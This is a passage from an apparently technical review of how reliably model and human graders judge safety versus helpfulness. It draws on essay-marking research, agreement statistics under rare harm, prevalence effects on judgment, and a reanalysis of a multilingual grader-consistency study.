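The format of the scale also affects reliability. *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) compared two ways of marking texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders. One used 14 yes/no criteria, each about a specific aspect of content, structure or language. The other used an overall scale plus broad scales for content, style and language correctness. The broad scales were more reliable than most of the yes/no criteria, both between raters and when the same rater marked a text again.

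Scores on a broad scale can be more reliable than answers to a narrow yes/no question, even though the yes/no question sounds easier. A broad scale lets small errors about different features cancel out, and a yes/no verdict discards information. Suppose two examiners' underlying impressions of a set of essays are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.80. If each examiner passes the half they rate higher, the correlation between their verdicts is only (2/π) × arcsin(0.80), or 0.59. The yes/no format makes their judgment look less reliable, although it is no worse. A yes/no safety verdict could look less reliable than a graded helpfulness score for the same reason.

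It is also hard to guess which criteria will work well. *Post hoc evaluation of analytic rating scales for improved functioning* checked five nine-point scales for second-language speaking against six guidelines by Linacre. Under these guidelines, for instance, each score should have at least ten observations, and better speakers should get higher scores on average. The scale for interaction with other speakers met all six guidelines, although it sounds like the most subjective of the five. The fluency and complexity scales each met only three. The guidelines test whether the steps of a scale work as intended, which is not quite the same as whether raters agree.

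### Vague and detailed descriptors

If loose wording makes a criterion unstable, more precise wording should help. Coherence is a good test case because researchers have often criticized its descriptors as vague. In *'Little coherence, considerable strain for reader'*, Knoch (2007) quotes typical phrases such as "a clear progression of ideas" and "lacking logical sequencing", which leave a lot to the examiner's judgment. As an alternative, Knoch adapted topical structure analysis, which tracks how each sentence's topic relates to those of the sentences before it.

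In *Diagnostic assessment of writing*, Knoch (2009) then tested a whole scale of this kind. Knoch first analyzed 601 scripts from a language test for new students at the University of Auckland, and used measurable features of the writing to draft the descriptors. Ten trained raters then marked 100 scripts with both the new scale and the test's existing scale, whose descriptors were less specific. With the new scale, the raters were generally more reliable and better at telling candidates apart. They also distinguished better between aspects of writing, and most preferred the new scale because it gave them more guidance.

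The result supports the idea that some of a criterion's apparent instability comes from its wording. However, an overall gain doesn't show that detail helps a vague criterion such as coherence more than a concrete one such as grammatical accuracy. A test of the wording explanation for safety would have to measure that difference. The new scale also directed raters to different features of the text, so it was partly a policy change as well as a clearer statement of the old standard.

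Sigott and Cesnik (2016) examined a writing scale one descriptor at a time, using assessors not yet trained to use it. Most of the descriptors were stable, but at least two at the pass level were not. Instability matters most at that level because it affects who passes. Similarly, rewording a safety rubric with nine clear rules and one vague one could leave most verdicts unchanged and flip mainly those that depend on the vague rule.

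From the fall of 2004, TestDaF examiners scored essays on nine specific criteria instead of three broader ones, a change that Eckes presents as one way to make examiners more consistent. Schipolowski and Böhme's results suggest that such a change has a drawback if the new criteria are too narrow to mark reliably. More detail seems to help more when it explains how to apply a scale than when it splits the scale into many small judgments.

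### Model graders as essay markers

ACER's *The Analysis of Rater Effects* teaches Rasch analysis using human marking data in which each of 8,296 school essays has scores from only two of the 16 raters. By contrast, in *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had each of twelve models mark the same 977 essays three times. The essays were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

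The models differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe model's scores averaged 189 points below them. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference between two sets of scores does not affect their correlation, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation alone would learn almost nothing about its severity.

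It is less clear whether models vary more than people. On the English essays, the gap between the most severe and most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the set, while the averages of the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Sunkavalli calculates that the models were 8 to 15 times as spread out, after adjusting for the number of raters. But the TestDaF examiners, who were also trained, spanned 4.26 logits, compared with 2.72 for the models on the Brazilian essays. Logits from two exams aren't directly comparable, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. Even so, the TestDaF figures suggest that near-perfect agreement isn't the normal result of training.

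A grader can also match human severity overall while differing on individual criteria, because the differences can cancel out in the total score. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a model was about as severe as a human expert when marking school writing, but it was more lenient on the development of ideas and more severe on language conventions. The study used only one expert, so it cannot show whether the model or the expert was unusual.

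Sunkavalli also had models mark some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric. With the Portuguese rubric, the order of the models from most lenient to most severe hardly changed. Kendall's tau was 0.89, meaning about 3 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places. With the English rubric, tau was only 0.56, or about 12 swaps.

The English result, which Sunkavalli treats as a sign of fragility, may have a simpler explanation. In the first set of English essays, the average severities of nine of the eleven models differed by at most about 7% of the score range, so small shifts are enough to reorder them. The Portuguese rubric also asked for five separate scores, while the English one asked for a single overall score. The test doesn't show whether the rewording affected some competencies more than others, but it should be possible to estimate this from the scores and both versions of the rubrics,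 which Sunkavalli has released.

The structure of the rubric also had a large effect. When the models gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, with the essays and language unchanged, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A comparison between a detailed safety rubric and a one-line helpfulness rubric could therefore show a difference that comes from the structure of the rubrics rather than from safety or helpfulness.

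### A result that reversed

The audit's analysis of halo, where one impression of an essay influences its scores on several criteria, is its most useful part for comparing dimensions. Sunkavalli measured how far a grader's scores on each criterion deviated from the Rasch model's predictions, then correlated these deviations across criteria. Unexpectedly high scores for both grammar and argument, for example, may be a sign of halo. The average correlation was 0.26 for the models marking Brazilian essays and 0.15 for human raters marking English essays, so the models seemed to show more halo than people.

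Sunkavalli then had the models mark the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters and analyzed everyone together, which reversed the result. On one set of essays, the models' halo values ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human raters' scores were the same as before, but their halo values rose because the analysis now included the models. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or humans show more halo.

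Comparing safety judgments on one benchmark with helpfulness judgments on another has the same weakness. The answers, the scale and the statistical analysis all differ, and any of these differences could create or hide a gap.

Halo can also affect such a comparison directly. If a grader scores both dimensions in one response, its judgment of an answer's helpfulness may influence its safety score. Sunkavalli found that scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls would make it easier to tell whether a rewording had affected the safety judgment itself, and would be closer to how a dedicated safety grader works.

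A model doesn't get tired as a human rater does, but its marking can drift suddenly when its developer replaces it with a new version. All five model updates that Sunkavalli studied changed how severely the model marked. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores on the Brazilian essays by 133 points, while the move from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

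The other effect resembles central tendency. The models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this difference is a statistical artifact, because some essays with very high human scores were marked too generously. For the English essays, Sunkavalli could reduce this problem by using one human rater's scores to sort the essays and the other's to judge the models. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. A grader's severity can depend on how good the answers are, which is one more reason to compare safety and helpfulness on a similar mix of clear and borderline cases.

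### Different criteria are hard for models and people

Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries provides the most direct evidence on whether a criterion can be hard to judge regardless of who judges it. Model graders departed from the Rasch model's predictions most often when rating consistency with the source, while human graders did so most often when rating coherence. The two groups differed little on the other two dimensions.

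The models' estimates of the summaries' overall quality had a correlation of 0.37 with those of the full human panel. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues compared only the three human experts with the seven larger models. But the two groups still disagreed about which individual judgments were difficult, with a correlation of 0.09 in both comparisons. The gap in consistency also remained, at 24 percentage points for the full panels and 26 for the experts and larger models.

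A simple form of differential severity doesn't explain the disagreement either. Cong and colleagues added a term for each rater's severity on each dimension and refitted the statistical model, but the correlation between human and model difficulty remained weak.

Consistency judgments were more likely to be easy for people but hard for models when the summary contained certain features, including digits and negations. The length of the source also helped predict these cases. Cong and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble checking facts. These features predicted the difficult cases only modestly well. All the models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so a stronger grader might not have this trouble.

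The results for coherence count against the view that vague criteria are always the unstable ones. Examiners have long complained about the criterion's wording, and it was the hardest dimension for the human raters, yet the models were most regular on it. The models may share a rough idea of coherent writing and apply it regardless of the rubric's wording. If so, their regularity would come from their training, and rewording the criterion would change little. Alternatively, coherence may have happened to be close to the single quality that the Rasch model assigned to each summary. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

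The findings suggest that criteria have no fixed ranking from stable to unstable, because how hard a criterion is to apply depends on the rater as well as the concept. Evidence that people disagree about harm therefore doesn't by itself show that model graders will be unstable on safety, and a model can grade safety consistently even if the concept is unclear.

### How far the analogy with safety holds

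Training is the most obvious difference between examiners and model graders. TestDaF selects experienced teachers, trains them on detailed guidelines and monitors their marking. Examiners still differ in severity, so after the sitting that Eckes studied, TestDaF put more emphasis on keeping each examiner's own marking consistent and began to adjust candidates' scores for severity.

Developers can similarly adjust a model grader by comparing its scores with human scores on a sample of answers. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 human-scored essays. Correcting each model's average severity reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of all essays that one severe model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular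 essays, which a single correction cannot remove. If a grader's severity also varies between dimensions, safety and helpfulness need separate corrections, and a new wording may require new ones.

Examiners also have more in common with each other than model graders do. The TestDaF examiners all taught German as a foreign language, and the exam's levels correspond to a published European scale of proficiency. Safety policies differ between companies, and a grader may come from a different developer than the policy it applies. Exam results may therefore understate how much model graders disagree on safety.

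Exam marking and safety grading also differ in how their dimensions relate. In Schipolowski and Böhme's study, content and structure were closely associated, although language correctness was distinct. An examiner who lets good structure influence the content score will therefore often be roughly right. This halo effect is more dangerous when the two qualities conflict. A grader that raises the safety score of instructions for making a poison because they are clear and well organized will misjudge the answers a safety grader exists to catch. It might make this mistake under every wording of the rubric and therefore look stable.

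Exams also supply plenty of evidence about each criterion. Every candidate's essay has some degree of grammatical accuracy, and Sunkavalli chose essays from across the range of human scores. An average TestDaF examiner gave about 94 scores on each criterion, and nearly all of them helped show where that examiner set the thresholds between scores. Most answers that a safety grader sees, however, contain no harm. If one answer in twenty is unsafe, 94 safety verdicts include only about five unsafe answers, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

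## How the rarity of harm distorts measures of stability

When harm is rare, the sample contains fewer unsafe answers, which also affects the usual measures of stability. Safety and helpfulness judgments can therefore get very different stability scores even when a grader applies both criteria equally well. Depending on the measure, safety judgments can look either fragile or stable.

### Agreement beyond chance

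Two graders that flag very few answers will agree on most answers by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of chance-corrected agreement between two raters, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random, but at its usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

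Two hypothetical graders agree on 95% of 1,000 answers. If each marks half the answers as unsafe, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.90. If each marks only 3% as unsafe, expected agreement is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or 0.14. Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two raters and with missing verdicts, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also gives 0.90 and 0.14 in these two cases.

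The two graders could also be one grader using two wordings of a rubric. If the rewording flips 5% of verdicts on each dimension, kappa could be 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.14 for safety.

In *High agreement but low Kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) treated this result as one of two paradoxes. The other is that kappa can be higher when raters use a label at different rates than when their rates match. Suppose one grader flags 5 of the 1,000 answers, and the other flags the same 5 and 50 more. They still agree on 95% of the answers, and kappa rises slightly, to 0.16, even though one grader now flags eleven times as many answers as the other.

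*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the statistician Kilem Gwet blamed kappa's calculation of expected agreement and proposed a coefficient called AC1 instead. With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is 2 × *F* × (1 − *F*), where *F* is the average share of answers that the raters flag, and it can never exceed 0.5. For the graders that flag 3%, expected agreement is 0.0582 and AC1 is 0.95.

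The choice of coefficient can change a study's conclusion. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76, which a widely used verbal scale labels "moderate" and "substantial". But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients aren't comparable, and that the scale, which was made for kappa, doesn't suit AC1.

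Kappa's defenders can reply that the low figure is correct when the rare cases are the ones that matter. Here are the invented verdicts of the graders that each flag 3%:

| | Grader B: unsafe | Grader B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: unsafe** | 5 | 25 |
| **Grader A: safe** | 25 | 945 |

The graders flagged 55 answers between them but agreed on only 5. That should worry a developer who relies on them to catch harm, and the kappa of 0.14 reflects this problem better than the AC1 of 0.95. If each grader flagged 3% of answers completely at random, the expected kappa would be 0 but the AC1 would be about 0.94, which is hard to accept from a measure meant to remove the effect of chance.

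However, a lower kappa for safety doesn't show that the grader judges safety less well. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and make their errors independently. The table shows what happens to these invented graders when only the share of unsafe answers changes:

| Truly unsafe | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
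| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

As harm becomes rarer, kappa falls by two-thirds while AC1 rises, even though the graders' error rates stay the same. Kappa is therefore useful for judging whether a particular set of flags is dependable, but neither coefficient allows a fair comparison between dimensions with different base rates. This matters for Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results, in which raw and chance-corrected agreement diverge.

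### False alarms among safe answers

Rare harm also makes the measured rate of harm very sensitive to false alarms. The rate that a grader reports is:

measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of unsafe answers that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it flags. Suppose the catch rate is 90% and a rewording raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. With these invented figures, the measured rates are:

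| Truly unsafe | Before rewording | After rewording | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 29% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 2% |

The grader's behavior changes in the same way in both rows, but the measured harm rate rises by nearly a third in one and hardly changes in the other. When only 2% of answers are unsafe, almost three-quarters of the flags are false alarms even before the rewording, so the measured rate mostly reflects how the grader treats safe answers.

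Missed harm has the opposite effect. If a rewording cuts the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the grader misses three times as many unsafe answers. The measured rate falls by 10 points when half the answers are unsafe, but by only 0.4 points, from 6.7% to 6.3%, when 2% are. In the second case, the grader's safety verdicts look almost perfectly stable.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If the error rates are known, the equation can be turned around:

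true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the invented grader, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) recovers the true rate of 2%. But developers have to estimate the error rates from human labels, and those estimates need to be very precise when harm is rare.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People and the grader label the same small sample of answers, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the grader's error rates. The grader then labels a much larger sample alone. The method calculates how many of these answers the grader would flag if the model's failure rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The model passes if the grader flags fewer answers than this lowered figure. The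 aim is to keep the risk of passing an unsafe model at a chosen level, such as 5%.

For the invented grader, a limit of 5% unsafe answers becomes a limit of 9.25% flagged answers. Suppose people have labeled 100 answers, two of them unsafe, and the grader has labeled 10,000. If we put the grader's true error rates into the formula, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the limit on flagged answers to about 5.4%. The model's true rate of unsafe answers is 2%, well within the 5% limit, but it would usually fail because the grader flags about 6.7% of its answers.

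Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when such a test is more powerful than one that uses only the human labels. Under this condition, the invented grader would help if the true rate were 40% and the limit 50%. With a true rate of 2% and a limit of 5%, it would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.5%. The same grader can therefore be good enough for a benchmark of harmful requests but nearly useless for measuring harm in ordinary conversations. The condition assumes large samples, and Feng and colleagues warn that its approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

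An alternative, prediction-powered inference, takes the grader's average verdict on the large sample and adds the average gap between human and grader verdicts on the small one. It usually had more power in the experiments, which used toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. But no practical method matched an ideal version of the test that used the grader's exact error rates.

The error rates also depend on the prompt. Feng and colleagues compared two single prompts with a combination of several prompts, and the combination caught more toxic comments and raised fewer false alarms than either single prompt. So if a developer took the invented grader's 8.7% flag rate after the rewording and corrected it with the false-alarm rate from before the rewording, the estimated harm rate would be 4.3%, more than twice the true rate.

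### Room to fall

A grader that guesses between two answers would match a human's choice about half the time. A grader that agrees with people on 83% of pairs can lose 33 percentage points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 62% can lose only 12. A dimension can therefore look stable because its agreement was already close to chance.

The rarity of harm can by itself make a grader agree with people less often on safety than on helpfulness. Suppose that, for both safety and helpfulness, a grader agrees with people on 90% of pairs with a clear difference and 55% of pairs without one. If 80% of pairs differ clearly in helpfulness, overall agreement on helpfulness is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55% = 83%. If most pairs contain two safe answers, so that only 20% differ clearly in safety, agreement on safety is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 55% = 62%.

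Now suppose, still with invented figures, that a rewording cuts agreement on the clear pairs from 90% to 70%. Agreement on helpfulness falls by 16 points and agreement on safety by 4. Comparing these drops would make helpfulness look four times as fragile, although the rewording had the same effect on the clear pairs in both. Dividing each drop by how far agreement originally was above chance helps only partly, because helpfulness still loses 48% of its margin and safety 33%. It is better to compare agreement on pairs of the same kind.

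Agreement can fall below the level expected by chance. If a rewording reversed a criterion's meaning, agreement could fall well below 50%, which would be a sign of systematic reversal rather than random choices.

For yes/no verdicts, the accuracy a grader can reach without detecting any harm depends on how common harm is. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a grader that calls everything safe is right 98% of the time. A grader that catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones is right 98.8% of the time. If this second grader started calling everything safe, its accuracy would fall by less than one point, compared with 44.5 points if half the answers were unsafe.

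### When rarity changes the judgment

Rarity can change people's judgments as well as the statistics. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The judgments of participants who kept seeing equal numbers of blue and purple dots didn't change.

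The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, told them to be consistent, or offered a bonus for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared in judgments closer to safety grading. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

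But rarity can also narrow a category. In a simulated search of airport baggage, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing them fell from 50% to 2%. Feedback likely explains the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without telling participants after each trial whether they were right. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed, so in Rasch terms rarity had changed their severity.

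Annotators who read hundreds of harmless answers without feedback may begin to flag milder answers than they did at first, which could affect the human labels used to check a safety grader. A model grader that receives each answer in a fresh prompt can't drift like this, because it doesn't see the earlier answers. However, developers sometimes save money by putting many answers into one prompt or grading them one after another in the same conversation.

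The closest test on language models comes from a different task. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide which papers belonged in five literature reviews, either one at a time or in batches of 20. The table shows how batching changed the share of papers that each model included, in percentage points:

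| Papers that belonged | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama's results resemble the human ones, since it included more papers when suitable papers were rare. GPT-5-mini's results are less consistent. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may drift toward including a middling share of each batch, but they caution that only one review was nearly balanced. The reviews also differed in their topics and criteria, so rarity may not explain the pattern. Telling the models the true share of suitable papers had little effect, and changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions in batches.

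In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five small open-weight models rated social media comments for harm in batches of 25. Regrouping the comments at random changed 13% to 16% of the verdicts, while rewording the instruction or renaming the comments' labels changed at most 4% to 7%, depending on the model. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time but 31% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 48% both ways.

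Random regrouping doesn't test the effect of rarity, because the average mix of comments stays the same. In a smaller experiment, Xie and Alanwar placed 144 borderline comments among either harmless or harmful ones. The surrounding comments affected the verdicts of nearly all the models, but the paper doesn't establish whether borderline comments seem worse among harmless ones, as the human experiments would lead us to expect.

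Evidence from conversations is no clearer. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models yes/no questions, including whether forum comments were appropriate, after a conversation history in which 90% of the answers were the same. The histories shifted the verdicts, and five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. But the formula for the bias score and the discussion of the results imply opposite directions for the shift, so the study can't show whether models give the rare answer more often or follow the majority. For forum comments, the uncertainty range for the effect also included zero.

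*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) found that a very small neural network favored the more common category, the opposite of what people do when they get no feedback. This is weak evidence about model graders, because the network was not a language model and learned from correct labels, which are a kind of feedback.

A better test would place the same borderline answers in batches where either 5% or 50% of the other answers were clearly unsafe, then repeat this for helpfulness with clearly unhelpful answers. Current evidence shows that neighboring answers can change a verdict, but it doesn't show that model graders become stricter when harm is rare.

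Xie and Alanwar's experiment also includes a comparison in which harm was common. Most of the models flagged about half the comments as harmful and marked about half of a set of school science answers as correct. When the models judged each item alone, rewording the instruction changed 3.1% to 5.3% of the verdicts on harm and 4.6% to 8.3% of those on correctness. Correctness was less stable in all five models. The experiment tested only one rewording per task, the rewording didn't change the definitions of the scores, and correctness differs from helpfulness. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that judgments of harm are always less stable.

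### What studies should report

A study that compares safety with helpfulness should report the base rate for each dimension, along with raw and chance-corrected agreement. It should also report how often the grader uses each label under each wording. For yes/no verdicts, readers can then calculate kappa or AC1.

Reports should also give separate error figures for safe and unsafe answers, because a single score can improve while one kind of error becomes more common. In one of Hida and colleagues' literature reviews, batching raised Llama's F2 score, a measure of accuracy that gives extra weight to missed papers, from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it corrected only 29 decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong. The model found more of the relevant papers but also wrongly included many more irrelevant ones. That may be worthwhile in a literature review, but whether it is worthwhile in a safety grader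 depends on how serious missed harm is relative to false alarms.

Flips under rewording should be split in the same way. The overall share of flips is then:

share of flips = base rate × flips among unsafe answers + (1 − base rate) × flips among safe answers

Measuring how often a rewording flips the grader's judgment of unsafe answers takes many unsafe answers. If the judgment flips on 2 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. With 40 flips among 400, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. At a base rate of 2%, getting 400 unsafe answers would require collecting about 20,000 answers, so it is more practical to add unsafe answers deliberately and use the formula to estimate the share of flips in ordinary use.

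The added unsafe answers should resemble the harm that occurs in practice. If they are unusually blatant, the grader will rarely change its verdicts on them, and its safety judgments will look more stable than they are. The grader should also judge each answer in a separate prompt, so that the added answers can't affect its verdicts on the others.

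## Safety and helpfulness graded on the same answers

A fair comparison of safety and helpfulness judgments needs the same answers, graders and kind of scale for both. The study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues comes closest. Six graders gave yes/no verdicts on whether each answer was safe and whether it was helpful. They also judged whether it refused the request, gave enough warnings, explained its decision and handled cultural details appropriately. The graders used the same rubric for every answer.

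### Two sets of questions

The questions came from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark. The first set covered advice in regulated industries and automated decisions about people. In a typical question, the user describes an applicant's salary, bank balance and credit history and asks for a suitable credit limit. The researchers took 50 of these questions and had GPT-4o-mini adapt each one to five other settings by changing names, places and currencies, for a total of 300 including the originals. The second set had 56 questions on violence, extremism, self-harm and crime.

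GPT-4o-mini also wrote all the answers. The researchers used Google Translate to put the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. For the advice questions, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each English answer in ten ways, such as more formally or with the verdict first. The study has no human labels, so it measures how consistent the graders are, not how accurate.

### Agreement between graders

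The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the six graders, with raw agreement in brackets:

| Language | Advice: safety | Advice: helpfulness | Violence: safety | Violence: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.60 (92.0%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| French | −0.02 (77.0%) | 0.32 (92.0%) | 0.61 (90.0%) | 0.77 (89.4%) |
| Arabic | −0.01 (79.1%) | 0.24 (91.7%) | 0.60 (91.2%) | 0.73 (86.9%) |
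| Farsi | −0.02 (77.0%) | 0.32 (92.0%) | 0.56 (90.7%) | 0.66 (84.0%) |
| Hindi | −0.03 (75.3%) | 0.26 (87.0%) | 0.48 (89.5%) | 0.76 (89.0%) |
| Telugu | −0.04 (77.7%) | 0.37 (92.5%) | 0.42 (90.3%) | 0.76 (88.7%) |

Alpha is lower for safety in every language and on both sets of questions. The French and Farsi results for advice match to two decimal places on all six criteria. That may be an error in the published table, in which case there are only five independent results for advice.

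On violence, the two measures point in opposite directions. Raw agreement is slightly higher for safety than for helpfulness in all six languages, while alpha is clearly lower. Alpha falls when one label dominates, and the published figures show how far this might explain the gap. Rearranging the formula for alpha gives:

expected disagreement = (1 − raw agreement) / (1 − alpha)

With two labels, expected disagreement is also 2 × *F* × (1 − *F*), where *F* is the share of verdicts with the rarer label. For the English answers on violence, this gives an *F* of about 11% for safety and 34% for helpfulness. If the safety verdicts had been as evenly split as the helpfulness verdicts, with the same raw disagreement of 8%, alpha for safety would have been 0.82, compared with 0.78 for helpfulness. The lower alpha for safety is therefore poor evidence that the graders agree less on safety. This doesn't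 prove that they agree more, because raw disagreement might well have risen too if more of the answers had been unsafe.

Rarity doesn't explain the gap in agreement for advice. There, *F* for the English answers is about 15% for safety and 6.5% for helpfulness, so the helpfulness verdicts are more lopsided, but the graders still agreed more on helpfulness by both measures.

Most of the gap between safety and helpfulness agreement comes from one grader, Claude Haiku 4.5. It judged most of the advice unsafe, and across languages its safety verdicts matched those of the other graders only 45% of the time on average. The other five graders each averaged between 79% and 85%, even counting their disagreements with Haiku. Without Haiku, those five agreed with each other on about 93% of safety verdicts and 94% of helpfulness verdicts. Their average kappa is still lower for safety, at about 0.07 against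 0.28, but very few of their verdicts were unsafe. GPT-4o-mini called every piece of advice safe in every language.

Haiku may have been the grader that followed the rubric. The rubric's examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences", and Haiku said it failed the answers because a language model should not give such advice. The other graders apparently gave this clause little weight and looked for something more obviously harmful. Without human labels, the study can't show which reading is right. Either way, the split looks more like a disagreement over what one clause requires than inconsistent judgments about harm, and a clearer clause might remove much of it.

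### One grader, several versions of an answer

Agreement between graders doesn't show whether any single grader is stable. For that, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts across the six language versions of an answer, and then across the paraphrases. The alphas are:

| Grader | Advice, translated: safety / helpfulness | Violence, translated: safety / helpfulness | Advice, paraphrased: safety / helpfulness |
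|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 / 0.34 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.34 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.13 / 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| Command-A | 0.09 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.24 |

Alpha is undefined for GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on translated advice because they never varied. In the other eleven comparisons across translations, safety has a lower alpha than helpfulness in nine.

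Command-A's verdicts on translated advice show that some of these comparisons are weak evidence. Its raw agreement across languages was 98.67% for safety and 88.97% for helpfulness, so its helpfulness verdicts changed about eight times as often. Yet alpha was lower for safety (0.09) than for helpfulness (0.45). The formula above implies that the rarer label made up about 0.7% of Command-A's safety verdicts and 11% of its helpfulness verdicts.

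When Command-A called an answer safe in one language, it was over 99% likely to call it safe in another, but it repeated an "unsafe" verdict only about 10% of the time. It repeated the rarer helpfulness verdict, presumably "unhelpful", about 51% of the time. However, only about 13 of its 1,800 safety verdicts (0.7%) were "unsafe", which is too few to say much about how stable its concept of harm is.

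The study's best evidence for a gap within a single grader comes from translated answers on violence. Five of the six graders were less consistent on safety than on helpfulness by both measures. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, with raw agreement of 85% for safety and 97% for helpfulness. The other four had gaps of about 1 to 5 percentage points.

However, helpfulness was unusually easy to judge here. GPT-4o-mini mostly answered the violent questions with refusals or standard disclaimers, and under the rubric a complete refusal is unhelpful. Judging helpfulness was therefore nearly the same as spotting a refusal, which is usually obvious in any language. In the same five graders, alpha for helpfulness was within 0.04 of alpha for refusal. Haiku was the exception, with 0.42 for helpfulness and 0.86 for refusal. An answer also counts as helpful under the rubric if it offers good alternatives,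 so Haiku may have graded refusals that came with suggestions inconsistently.

Paraphrasing the advice mostly reversed the pattern. Alpha was higher for safety than for helpfulness in four of the six graders, and raw agreement was higher for safety in five. With the same rubric and original answers, Llama and Gemma each had a lower alpha for safety than for helpfulness when the advice was translated, but a much higher one when it was paraphrased. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is simply the more fragile dimension.

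Some of these changed verdicts may have been correct. Two of the ten paraphrases deliberately made the endorsement stronger or weaker, and a confident statement that someone is an excellent candidate for a loan could reasonably fail a safety check that a hedged version passes. Translation can also alter an answer. The graders ran at their default temperature, with no repeated runs of identical prompts to measure noise, so an unknown share of the changes is random.

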